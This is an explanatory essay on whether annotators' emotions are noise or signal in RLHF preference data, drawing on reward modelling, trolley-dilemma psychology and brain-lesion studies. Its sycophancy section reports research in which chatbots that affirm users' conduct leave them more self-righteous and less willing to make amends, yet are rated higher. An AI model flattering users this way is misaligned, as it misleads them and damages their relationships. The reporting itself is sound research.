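# Are human emotional reactions noise or signal in preference data for AI?

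## Preference labels, emotions, and what noise and signal mean

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human opinion. They show a person two answers to the same message, ask which is better, and use large numbers of such choices to adjust the model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make the choices, called annotators, include paid raters and ordinary users whom an app asks to compare two replies. A reply can alarm, comfort or disgust an annotator, and that feeling can determine which answer they pick. People disagree about whether this spoils the data or improves it, and the answer depends a good deal on what the data is meant to measure.

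The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly says that the user will be fine and should practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful and that panic is a normal reaction, then suggests one quick practice run, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and getting some rest. If an annotator picks the second reply because it moved them, the training data will usually show only that it was preferred to the first.

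The two replies differ in warmth, but the second also has more usable advice. Nobody can tell from the choice alone whether the annotator's feeling was a response to the tone, the advice, or both.

### From a choice to a trained model

Standard RLHF has three steps. Developers first take a model that can only continue text and train it on examples of good answers until it responds to questions. Annotators then compare pairs of outputs. Each comparison produces a preference label, which records which output the annotator judged better. Developers use these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to give an output a single score. In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much during this step. Because the training favors whatever earns a high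 score, a small bias in the labels can become a larger bias in the finished chatbot.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the warm reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 in 100 annotators will prefer the warm reply. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3.0 gives about 0.95.

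Training works in reverse, inferring the scores from the annotators' choices. For each label, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. At a gap of 1.0, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks the warm reply and 1.31 if they pick the blunt one, so labels that were given a low probability change the scores more. In the simplest case, with many labels on one pair, the scores settle where the predicted share of choices equals the observed share. If 73% of annotators choose the warm reply, the gap settles near 1.0, whatever their reasons. A real reward model also pools evidence across pairs, learning which features of a text tend to win and giving credit for those features in answers no annotator has seen.

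The probability that an annotator prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. The RLHF Book points out that adding the same constant to both scores leaves this probability unchanged. An emotion therefore affects preference data only when it changes how the annotator rates one reply relative to the other. If a bad mood lowers an annotator's opinion of both replies by the same amount, it doesn't change the label.

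Other information is lost too. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct; the annotator only preferred it to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. He also describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators could add notes and marked their preference on an eight-point scale. Reward model training still reduced the eight points to a binary choice, so an annotator who was deeply moved by a reply counts the same as one who only slightly preferred it.

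It is hard to say how much of a current chatbot comes from labels of this kind. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and developers can often check answers in mathematics or code automatically. They use preferences where there is no right answer to check. Lambert gives examples in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the course that goes with the book: which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, which tone is kinder. Even there, developers often use AI judges alongside human ones, and the balance between the two in the latest models is not public. But what human annotators still judge includes much of what people have feelings about. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the considerations behind the company's reward signals.

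### Noise, bias and signal

People often call emotional reactions noisy in the everyday sense, where "noise" means any disturbance. The technical sense is narrower. Olivier Sibony, who wrote the book *Noise* with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, told McKinsey Quarterly that noise is "unwanted variability" in professional judgments, and he stressed "unwanted". If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, and the variation is a fault. In other settings, variation is harmless or even welcome. So calling variation in judgments noise requires first deciding that the judgments should agree, and about what.

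For preference labels, that decision means choosing a target, which is what a developer wants the labels to measure, such as the quality of an answer or the annotator's considered values. Signal is variation in the labels that carries information about the target. Random noise is variation unrelated to the target that averages out over many labels. Systematic bias is error in measuring the target that pushes the labels in one direction, so averaging does not remove it.

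Suppose the target is factual accuracy and the two replies to the panicking user are equally accurate. Ideal labels would split evenly. Real annotators sometimes misread a line or click the wrong button, and some of these mistakes favour one reply and some the other. With 100 labels, the share for the warm reply will typically be about five percentage points away from 50%, and with 10,000 labels about half a point away. Now suppose warmth also makes annotators in general see the warm reply as one point better on the formula's scale. The share rises to 73% and stays there with 10,000 labels, so collecting more data only makes the developers more confident in a figure that is wrong for their purpose.

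Random noise that averages out leaves the better reply ahead but shrinks the gap that the reward model learns. In the earlier example, the warm reply really is better by 1.0. If a fifth of the annotators choose by coin flip, its share of the votes falls from 73% to about 68.5%, and the learned gap falls from 1.0 to about 0.78.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this distinction to the annotator's state of mind in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The effects of mood and fatigue will average out over more labels if they are independent across annotators and centred on a stable preference. But if many annotators share a state over a long period and it pushes their judgments in one direction, its effect remains, even when they never influence one another. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, so it gives a reason to look for such a shift but doesn't estimate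 its size in real data.

Noise is also easier to detect than bias. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, a book excerpt on the journalist Maria Shriver's website, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare the two to shots at a target. A biased team's shots land systematically off the mark, while a noisy team's shots scatter. Someone who sees only the back of the target, with no bullseye on it, can see how widely the shots scatter but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place. Developers with a set of preference labels are often in this position. They can measure how much annotators disagree, but if every annotator warmed to the same reply for a reason unrelated to what the labels are meant to measure, the labels would agree perfectly and still be biased.

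### One reaction, several targets

Whether the annotator's emotional reaction to the warm reply is signal depends on the target. If the target is the reply this annotator would want in the user's place, the reaction is signal, and probably better signal than a checklist would give. If the target is factual accuracy, the reaction biases the label, at least when warm replies are no more accurate than blunt ones. If the target is the reply that will get the user through the presentation, the reaction could be signal or bias, depending on whether comfort helps people prepare.

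Developers rarely spell out exactly what they want labels to measure, so annotators decide for themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", a word many labelling tasks use. One annotator may read it as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive" and a third as "actionable". An annotator who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will give the same answer next month and so pass any consistency test. The labels express a real preference, but they don't measure what a developer who wanted informative answers was looking for. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore place labels on a spectrum from no signal to the full signal of a stable preference, and they list emotional support among the tasks where people may be forming a preference on the spot.

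People can rate flattering replies highly even when those replies make them less willing to repair a relationship. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which tended to affirm what they had done, and the rest talked to a version that did not. Those who got the sycophantic version were roughly 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, participants imagined themselves in conflicts where a crowd of readers had judged their side to be wrong, and their conviction rose more, by about 62% and 43%. Across the experiments, people still rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic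 models more.

Those ratings accurately measure what people like, but they are a flawed measure of good advice. Many people's ratings err in the same direction, so averaging them will not correct the error. However, a warm style may not be to blame. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the style of the reply separately from its content, and a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to conviction or willingness to make amends. The harm came from telling people they were right. These participants were also judging replies about themselves, or imagining that they were, whereas a paid annotator reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to feel flattered.

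Even when the raters are experts, researchers have to choose a target. In 2025 OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 chatbot responses to serious mental health situations. The company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the experts agreed on whether a response was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. This rate doesn't distinguish error from reasonable disagreement. If each situation has one right response, at least one clinician was wrong in every disagreement, as with Sibony's two doctors. But some of the disagreement is information about the range of good practice if competent clinicians can reasonably differ on how to speak to someone in distress.

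### Where the feeling comes from

Psychologists use "affect" as the general word for feeling, including emotions, moods and gut reactions, and they sort it by cause. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, separates integral emotion, which arises from the judgment or choice at hand, from incidental emotion, which arises from something else and carries over. Someone viewing a flat may feel uneasy because the bedroom smells of damp, which is an integral emotion. If they are also irritable because of a quarrel at breakfast, that irritability is incidental, but it may still make them judge the flat more harshly.

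Moods can carry over even into unrelated judgments. In a 1983 experiment that Lerner and colleagues describe, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read newspaper stories that put them in a good or bad mood, then estimate how many people die of various causes. Readers of the negative stories gave more pessimistic estimates than readers of the positive ones, and it made no difference whether the story was related to the cause of death. People are typically unaware of this effect. For an annotator, tenderness toward a kind reply is integral affect, while exhaustion at the end of a shift or distress from a previous task is incidental.

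Integral affect can mislead, and incidental affect sometimes does little lasting harm, so keeping only the labels that integral affect shaped is a fair first rule but an unreliable one. For example, a person who is afraid of flying may drive instead, although driving the same distance is far more likely to kill them. Their fear is about the flight itself, yet it leads them to the more dangerous choice. Incidental affect does little lasting harm when it differs between annotators and pushes their choices in no common direction. It becomes a bias when many annotators share it, as a whole team might after a week of disturbing material, and it favours one sort of reply over another.

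So neither the presence of a feeling nor its cause is enough to determine how useful a label is. One remaining question is whether emotion improves or degrades moral judgment, which annotators use when deciding whether a reply is cruel, unfair or dangerous. The other is what developers should do with a label that a feeling helped to decide. They could keep it, give it less weight, try to correct it or ask the annotator again, and the choice depends partly on why they want annotators' judgments.

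## Fast feeling and slow reasoning in moral judgment

Psychologists have mostly studied how emotion affects moral judgment by asking people about trolley dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. These dilemmas are useful because they set a strong feeling against simple arithmetic, though annotators will rarely read anything like them. Twenty-five years of experiments have made it seem less certain than it first did that someone who chooses to save more lives has let reasoning override emotion.

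### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them by hitting a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. Most people approve of hitting the switch. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again about to kill five people, but the bystander is on a footbridge above the track, next to a large stranger. The bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing the stranger in front of it, which will kill him. Most people say pushing him is wrong, although it would also kill one person and save five.

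Both cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. Approving the harm is the utilitarian response, because utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences for everyone. Psychologists call refusal the deontological response, after moral theories built on duties and rights. These labels classify people's answers but don't show how they reached them. A person who refuses to push may believe that the stranger has a right not to be killed, or may simply hate the idea of doing it.

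Philosophers have struggled to find a principle that separates the two cases. One suggestion is that pushing uses the stranger as a means, whereas the person on the side track is only in the way. This doesn't explain people's judgments about a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body didn't stop it. Hitting the switch in this variant also uses someone as a means, and most people still approve.

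Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, looked for a psychological explanation. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional response and the thought of hitting a switch does not. To test this, they wrote 60 dilemmas, some moral and some about ordinary matters such as whether to take a bus or a train. They classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than redirect an existing threat, which made the footbridge case personal and the switch case impersonal. Nine students answered the dilemmas in a brain scanner, and nine more did so in a second experiment.

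Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in regions linked to working memory. In the second experiment, which also timed the answers, people who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than people who rejected it, as expected if they first had to overcome a feeling. The other dilemmas showed no such difference.

The same group then studied difficult personal dilemmas in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004). These dilemmas engaged brain regions involved in abstract reasoning and self-control, and one of them, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was more active when people gave the utilitarian answer. Together, the two studies suggested a dual-process theory in which people have an automatic emotional reaction against direct harm and a slower, more deliberate process for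 adding up outcomes, and the two compete in cases like the footbridge dilemma.

The scans are limited evidence because they covered only nine people, and because most brain regions have several functions, so activity in a region linked to emotion doesn't prove that the person felt any. The response times are weaker evidence still. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them and found that some of the "personal" dilemmas offered no good reason for the harm. Nearly everyone rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for refusals. In dilemmas with a real conflict, approving took no longer than refusing. Greene (2009) accepted in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that the original effect was an artifact.

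He still defended the theory. By then he had other evidence for it, including a study in which a good mood made people more willing to push the stranger, and three studies in which patients with emotion-related brain damage gave more utilitarian answers than other people. He also had a newer experiment of his own, in which people judged difficult dilemmas while doing a distracting task. The distraction slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. This asymmetry is real but limited, because distracted people still gave the utilitarian answer about as often as everyone else.

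### Reasons that arrive afterwards

On Greene's account, reasoning can override an emotional reaction. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), gave reasoning a much smaller role. His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say it was wrong, and only then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the siblings will suffer emotionally, although in the story they do not. Many end up insisting they just know it is wrong.

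Haidt argues that a quick intuition produces a moral judgment, and that reasoning mostly comes later, to defend it as a lawyer defends a client. That defence may still trigger a new intuition in somebody else. People can also change their own minds in private, either through logic alone or by imagining someone else's position and coming to feel differently about the case. But Haidt thinks people rarely reason their way past an intuition on their own, and that they do so mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare.

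Some of his evidence comes from stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. He and two colleagues told such stories to Americans and Brazilians. Most participants agreed that nobody had been hurt, but usually still called the acts wrong. How much it would bother them to watch predicted their verdicts better than any harm they claimed to see.

The Julie and Mark story is less decisive than its fame suggests. In the original study, 20% of participants initially said that the siblings' behaviour was acceptable, and 32% said so after an interviewer had challenged everyone's reasons. Most of those who condemned it did not change their minds, as Haidt would predict, but argument persuaded more people than it would if reasoning only justified judgments already made. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) re-examined the story and questioned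 whether it supports the view that moral judgments come straight from feeling. One difficulty is that participants may not believe the assurance that no harm was done. If they think that such behaviour is seriously risky, they have a reason to condemn it, even if the interviewer has ruled that reason out.

Haidt's "intuition" is also broader than emotion. He defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly, with a sense of good or bad, and without awareness of the steps behind it. He treats intuition and reasoning as two kinds of thinking. He does not claim that people should trust their intuitions, and he cites research in which following moral intuitions led to bad public policy.

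If Greene is right, giving annotators more time and asking them to think carefully should move some labels towards whichever answer has the better consequences. If Haidt is right, most labels should stay the same and only the written explanations should improve, which would make those explanations poor evidence of what caused the labels. Haidt also points to research in which asking people to give reasons for an attitude temporarily changed it, so asking annotators to explain a choice may change the choice.

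### What a single choice cannot show

A utilitarian answer to the footbridge case has at least two possible causes. The person may have given more weight to the five lives, or may have felt less horror at pushing someone. Counting answers cannot distinguish between these causes.

In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied a method called process dissociation to this problem, using two versions of each dilemma. In the incongruent version, the harm saves more people than it hurts, as in the footbridge case, so concern for outcomes and aversion to harm favour opposite choices. In the congruent version, the harm does more damage than doing nothing would, so both considerations favour refusing.

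The method supposes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it does, the person rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. In the remaining share of cases, 1 − U, an aversion to causing harm decides the answer with probability D, and the person rejects the harm in both versions. If neither is in control, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

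P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose people reject the harm in 90% of congruent cases and 60% of incongruent ones. Then U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30, and D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Now suppose a change, such as a drug or new instructions, cuts rejection in the incongruent cases from 60% to 40%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

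| | Rejects harm, incongruent | Rejects harm, congruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| More concern for outcomes | 40% | 93% | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Less aversion to harm | 40% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.57 |

The standard dilemmas show the same 40% in both cases, but the congruent dilemmas distinguish the two. People who come to care more about outcomes become slightly more likely to refuse pointless harm. People who lose some of their aversion to harm accept it in 30% of the cases where it makes things worse, three times as often as before.

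A preference label also doesn't show why the annotator chose it. Suppose a user asks whether to expose a friend's secret to protect several other people, and an annotator prefers the reply that recommends doing so. The annotator may have thought hard about the people at risk or may not have cared much about the friend. A developer could learn more from a second prompt in which exposing the secret helps nobody. If the annotator still prefers exposure there, concern for the others probably didn't decide the first label.

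Process dissociation assumes that aversion to harm decides a judgment only when concern for outcomes does not. This is a modelling choice and may not describe how anyone thinks. D also mixes aversion to harm with a general dislike of intervening. Refusing usually means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes intervening will get a high D even without strong feelings about harm.

### Taking away the chance to think

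If utilitarian answers need deliberation, people should give fewer of them when deliberation is difficult. Researchers have tested this in four main ways. Some give participants a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots (cognitive load). Some tire or stress them first (depletion), and some set a time limit or enforce a delay. Others try to prompt a way of thinking, such as by telling people to reflect or giving them puzzles on which hasty answers tend to be wrong (induction).

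Early results conflicted, and many of the studies were small. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues ran a larger test with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Each person answered four trolley-type dilemmas. In one experiment, people answered either under time pressure or after a delay, and in the other, they answered with or without cognitive load. Neither time pressure nor cognitive load affected their moral judgments.

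A 2024 meta-analysis then pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts, but it was very small, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). It fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). If half of people would approve of the harm when they can't deliberate, an effect of this size means that roughly 52% would approve when they can. At the top of the confidence interval, the figure would still be only about 55%.

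Greene had argued that only difficult personal dilemmas, like the footbridge, give his theory a fair test. The effect in studies that used only these was 0.05, again not significant. Twelve of the studies, with 2,577 participants, allowed a process-dissociation analysis, which should pick up a change in U even if a change in D hides it. The effect on U was 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23. Some small studies with unwelcome results also appeared to have gone unpublished. One standard correction for this moved the overall estimate to −0.02 and another to −0.11, though the second is known to overcorrect.

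These figures are stronger evidence against a large average effect than for no effect at all. The results varied a lot between studies, so deliberation may matter for some people or some dilemmas. Weak manipulations could also hide a real effect. Studies that confirmed their manipulation had worked found a small effect, 0.11, which was significantly above zero but not significantly different from the effect in the other studies. Depletion studies come closest to the state of an annotator at the end of a long shift. Their average effect was larger than that of most other types, but not reliably different from zero.

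Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, reviewed 53 articles and reached a more favourable verdict. He concluded that controlled thinking does drive utilitarian judgments, while what drives deontological ones depends on whether the influence is positive or negative. The two reviews addressed different questions. Klenk covered any situational factor that can change an answer, including mood, wording, and whether people read the dilemma in a foreign language, and he reported average effects for 36 significant factors. Starting from factors that work helps show what can influence people, but it is a poor way to learn whether a particular influence works on average, because failed attempts count for less.

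Several of those factors also have the ambiguity that process dissociation was meant to resolve. People give more utilitarian answers in a foreign language, and Klenk suggests that the effort of using one probably stimulates cognitive control. Other researchers think that a foreign language dulls the emotional force of the story. Order effects fit the theory less well. If people judge the footbridge case first, they often reject hitting the switch too. The meta-analysis is the better evidence on the narrower question of whether deliberation by itself makes people more utilitarian, and it shows hardly any effect.

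One reason may be that a concern for numbers can itself be quick. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) tested whether people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save five notice that refusing means more deaths. In their first study, 261 people answered dilemmas in which the sacrifice would save more people than it killed and reversed ones in which it would save fewer, and rated their confidence in each answer. People who refuse the sacrifice in both kinds of dilemma should be equally confident about both if they ignore the numbers, but they were less confident when refusing meant that more people would die. A demanding memory task did not weaken this effect, a finding that two further studies tested again. People were apparently sensitive to the larger number without having to reason about it.

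People can notice a consideration without acting on it, so these studies don't prove that people reach utilitarian answers by intuition. Greene's own distraction experiment offers a more direct hint that saving the greater number may be the easy answer for some people. When nothing distracted them, participants who often gave utilitarian answers were faster to give those answers than to refuse, while participants who seldom gave them were faster to refuse.

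These results do not show that emotion is unimportant. Greene made two separate claims, that refusals come from fast, automatic processing and that they come from emotion. Memory tasks and time limits test the first claim. They provide little evidence of how upset participants were, and the meta-analysis excluded studies that manipulated mood. A person can think about the footbridge for an hour and still feel just as strongly. So giving annotators more time does not remove emotion from their labels. Developers also have little reason to expect that hurrying annotators will shift them towards rigid rules.

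### Feelings as stored experience

If fast responses can favour either answer, it matters where they come from. Greene's group traced them partly to social emotions that we inherited from primate ancestors and that culture and experience refine. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett and the philosopher Peter Railton give experience a larger role. On their view, a feeling about an action can be a summary of how similar actions have turned out before.

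Greene, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, describes moral judgment as the work of general brain systems, including those that represent value and exercise control, rather than of a special moral faculty. Cushman and Crockett borrow their account of value from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. It distinguishes two ways to choose. One is to picture what each action would lead to and compare the results, which is flexible but slow. The other is to keep a single number for each kind of action and consult it when choosing, which is quick because the number reflects only how well the action has gone in the past.

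A simple rule keeps the number up to date:

V = V + a(r − V)

V is the stored value of an action, r is how good or bad the latest outcome was, and a is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the value. The term in brackets is the surprise, the gap between the latest outcome and what the stored value predicted.

Suppose a child starts with no feeling either way about mocking people who are upset, so V is 0. Each time the child does it or sees it done, the result is bad, and r is −10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first experience changes V to 0 + 0.1 × (−10 − 0) = −1. The second changes it to −1 + 0.1 × (−10 + 1) = −1.9. Each step is smaller than the last because the outcome is less surprising. After ten experiences, V is −10 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about −6.5. The child may have forgotten all ten by then, but mockery now feels bad as soon as it comes up.

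Suppose that child grows up to be an annotator and compares two replies, one of which mocks a grieving user. The annotator recoils and picks the other. They may be unable to explain the choice beyond "it's cruel", and Haidt's interviewer could probably win the argument. But the reaction draws on more cases of how such remarks affect people than the annotator could list, so it is signal if the label is meant to measure how the reply would affect the user. Telling the annotator to ignore the feeling would discard most of what they know about the subject.

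The same rule explains why feelings can be out of date. Suppose circumstances change after those ten experiences, and the action now leads to an outcome of +5 every time. V rises with each one, but it is still slightly negative after seven good outcomes and only passes zero on the eighth. Until then, the action still feels wrong, even though it has become harmless or even helpful. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay but make the feeling less stable. At a rate of 0.5, a single unusual outcome of −10 takes V from 0 to −5. The feeling can also stay out of date forever, since someone who avoids an action because it feels wrong never sees the good outcomes that would correct the feeling.

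The footbridge case is new in a stronger sense. Pushing someone off a high place has caused harm in practically every case that anyone has seen or heard of, and none of those pushes saved five lives. The aversion to pushing reflects ordinary cases very well, but it carries no information about this one, because the experience behind it never included the feature that makes the case a dilemma. Julie and Mark may be a similar case. An aversion to incest reflects a world in which incest often does damage, and it doesn't disappear when a psychologist writes a story in which incest does none.

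Annotators face some situations of this kind when they judge chatbots. Among people, a warm and patient answer takes effort, so it has usually been a fair sign that the speaker cares and has paid attention. A chatbot can produce the same warmth without that effort, whether or not its advice is good. An annotator who trusts a reply because it sounds kind is therefore relying on a sign that may not work for software. Annotators might learn this in time, but only if they find out how the advice worked out. They usually don't, because they read a stranger's conversation, pick a reply and move on to the next pair.

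The learning account is still a theory about moral feelings, and a stored value is only as reliable as the outcomes it was learned from. In the formula, r is whatever felt good or bad to the learner, which could be another person's pain but could also be a parent's anger or the laughter of friends. A child whose neighbours punish a harmless habit will come to feel that the habit is wrong by the same steps, and will reach the same value of −6.5 after ten punishments.

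## Moral judgment in people with brain damage or psychopathy

If a feeling about an action stores what a person has learned from similar actions, losing that feeling should make their judgment worse in some cases, whereas if the feeling mostly gets in the way, losing it should make their judgment better. Psychologists have tested this in people whose emotional responses are weak because of brain damage or psychopathy. Both groups condemn most ordinary wrongs much as other people do. Patients with one kind of brain damage judge a narrow set of cases differently, and the evidence that people with psychopathy judge differently is weaker than their reputation suggests.

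### Decisions without gut feelings

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPFC) lies low in the middle of the brain's frontal lobes. Tumour surgery, burst blood vessels and head injuries can damage it. Adults with this damage can usually still reason and talk normally, and they can explain what society counts as right and wrong. But their families often say they have changed and show little guilt, embarrassment or empathy.

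The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain why people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPFC) make bad decisions. When an action turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart or nausea, and the brain links that reaction to the situation. When a similar choice comes up, the brain reproduces the reaction or a trace of it, which steers the person away from the bad option before they have worked through the consequences. In Damasio's view, VMPFC damage breaks this link, so patients have to work out the pros and cons of every choice.

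His colleague Antoine Bechara and others tested this with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw from four decks. Some decks pay $100 a card and others $50, but the $100 decks also carry losses big enough to make them the worse choice. Most healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks, while VMPFC patients keep drawing from the $100 ones. The result fits the hypothesis but has other explanations. Healthy players often know which decks are bad, so they may not need a bodily hint, and patients may find it hard to give up a deck that paid well at first.

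The hypothesis predicts that these patients will lack the warning most people feel at the thought of pushing a stranger off a footbridge.

### Six patients and fifty scenarios

Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested that prediction in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They compared six people who had suffered VMPFC damage on both sides of the brain as adults with 12 healthy people and 12 people whose brain damage spared the areas thought to matter for emotion. They included the second comparison group because any brain injury might change a person's answers. The six patients had IQs from 84 to 143. All had abnormally weak bodily responses to emotionally charged pictures, and a clinician rated their loss of empathy as severe in five cases and moderate in one.

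Every participant answered 50 scenarios, of which 18 had no moral content, 11 were impersonal dilemmas like the switch case, and 21 were personal dilemmas like the footbridge case. The patients' answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios did not differ reliably from the other participants' answers, but the patients approved of harm in more of the personal dilemmas.

The researchers then divided the personal scenarios by how much the comparison groups agreed. In the eight low-conflict scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, nearly everyone gave the same answer. The other 13 were high-conflict scenarios that split opinion, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people.

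The patients rejected the harm in every low-conflict case, as the comparison groups did. In the high-conflict cases, their odds of approving were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the group with other brain damage. Odds are the chance of approving divided by the chance of refusing, so if a healthy person approved 40% of the time, a patient would approve about 76% of the time. The patients approved more often than either group in all 13 high-conflict cases.

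A separate group of volunteers had rated the actions proposed in the low-conflict cases about as emotional as those in the high-conflict cases, so the patients gave normal answers to some very upsetting questions. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they were relying on rules they still knew, such as "don't harm people" and "save as many as you can". Those rules all favour refusal in the low-conflict cases but clash in the high-conflict ones, where most people's feelings help them decide. This account is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why patients who know both rules so often follow the one about saving lives.

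The low-conflict cases are also a weak test of whether the patients had lost their aversion to harm. Hardly anyone would approve of abandoning a baby for convenience, so a patient with very little aversion might still reject it just from knowing the rule. Process dissociation would be a better test, because its congruent dilemmas keep the same harmful act and change only how much good it does.

### Failed murders and unfair offers

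Other researchers soon found the same pattern. In Italy, *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. The patients accepted more personal harms and did so faster, as expected if they had a weaker feeling to overcome. Thomas and colleagues (2011) found that patients approved of more high-conflict harms whether the harm was direct or indirect, and whether they imagined acting themselves or judged someone else. Their answers therefore don't depend on imagining physically pushing someone.

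These studies did not establish whether the feeling was missing at the moment of choice. Moretto and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises when emotion makes a person sweat slightly, while people considered such dilemmas. According to the review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger responses were less willing to endorse the harm, and VMPFC patients showed no such response before endorsing it.

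People disagree about the right answers to sacrificial dilemmas, so these dilemmas can't settle whether the patients judge badly or only differently. Failed attempts to harm someone are easier to assess. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) gave short stories about everyday life to nine VMPFC patients, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people. In each story, a character either meant to harm someone or did not, and either caused harm or did not. For example, a character might put sugar in a friend's coffee, believing it is poison. Participants rated each action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

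The groups gave similar ratings to harmless acts, accidents and successful attempts to harm, but the patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than the others did. All nine patients even judged failed attempts, such as trying to poison a friend and failing, more leniently than accidents, such as poisoning a friend by mistake.

The patients still had the concept of intention, since they rated a failed attempt as worse than an innocent act. Young and colleagues suggest that they understood what the character was trying to do but didn't feel the horror this normally provokes, so they relied on the outcome. The study did not measure emotion during the task, so this is an inference from the patients' known deficits. If it is right, the missing emotion normally leads people to give proper weight to a harmful intention, which matters because someone who has tried to poison a friend may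 try again. An annotator needs to weigh the same sort of fact when a chatbot tries to manipulate a user who doesn't fall for it.

People with VMPFC damage can still have strong emotional reactions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who cared only about money would accept any offer. VMPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled frustration, because such patients can feel little for others and still become very angry when someone treats them badly. The distinction is plausible, but it allows the same injury to explain both too little emotion and too much. At the least, the patients' rejection of unfair offers rules out describing them as purely rational.

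People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPFC) may also have impaired intentional moral judgment. Cameron, Reber and colleagues, in *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments* (2018), used a mathematical model to separate intentional moral judgments from spontaneous ones. VMPFC patients showed weaker judgments of both kinds. If the damage affected only quick emotional reactions, their intentional judgments should have been normal.

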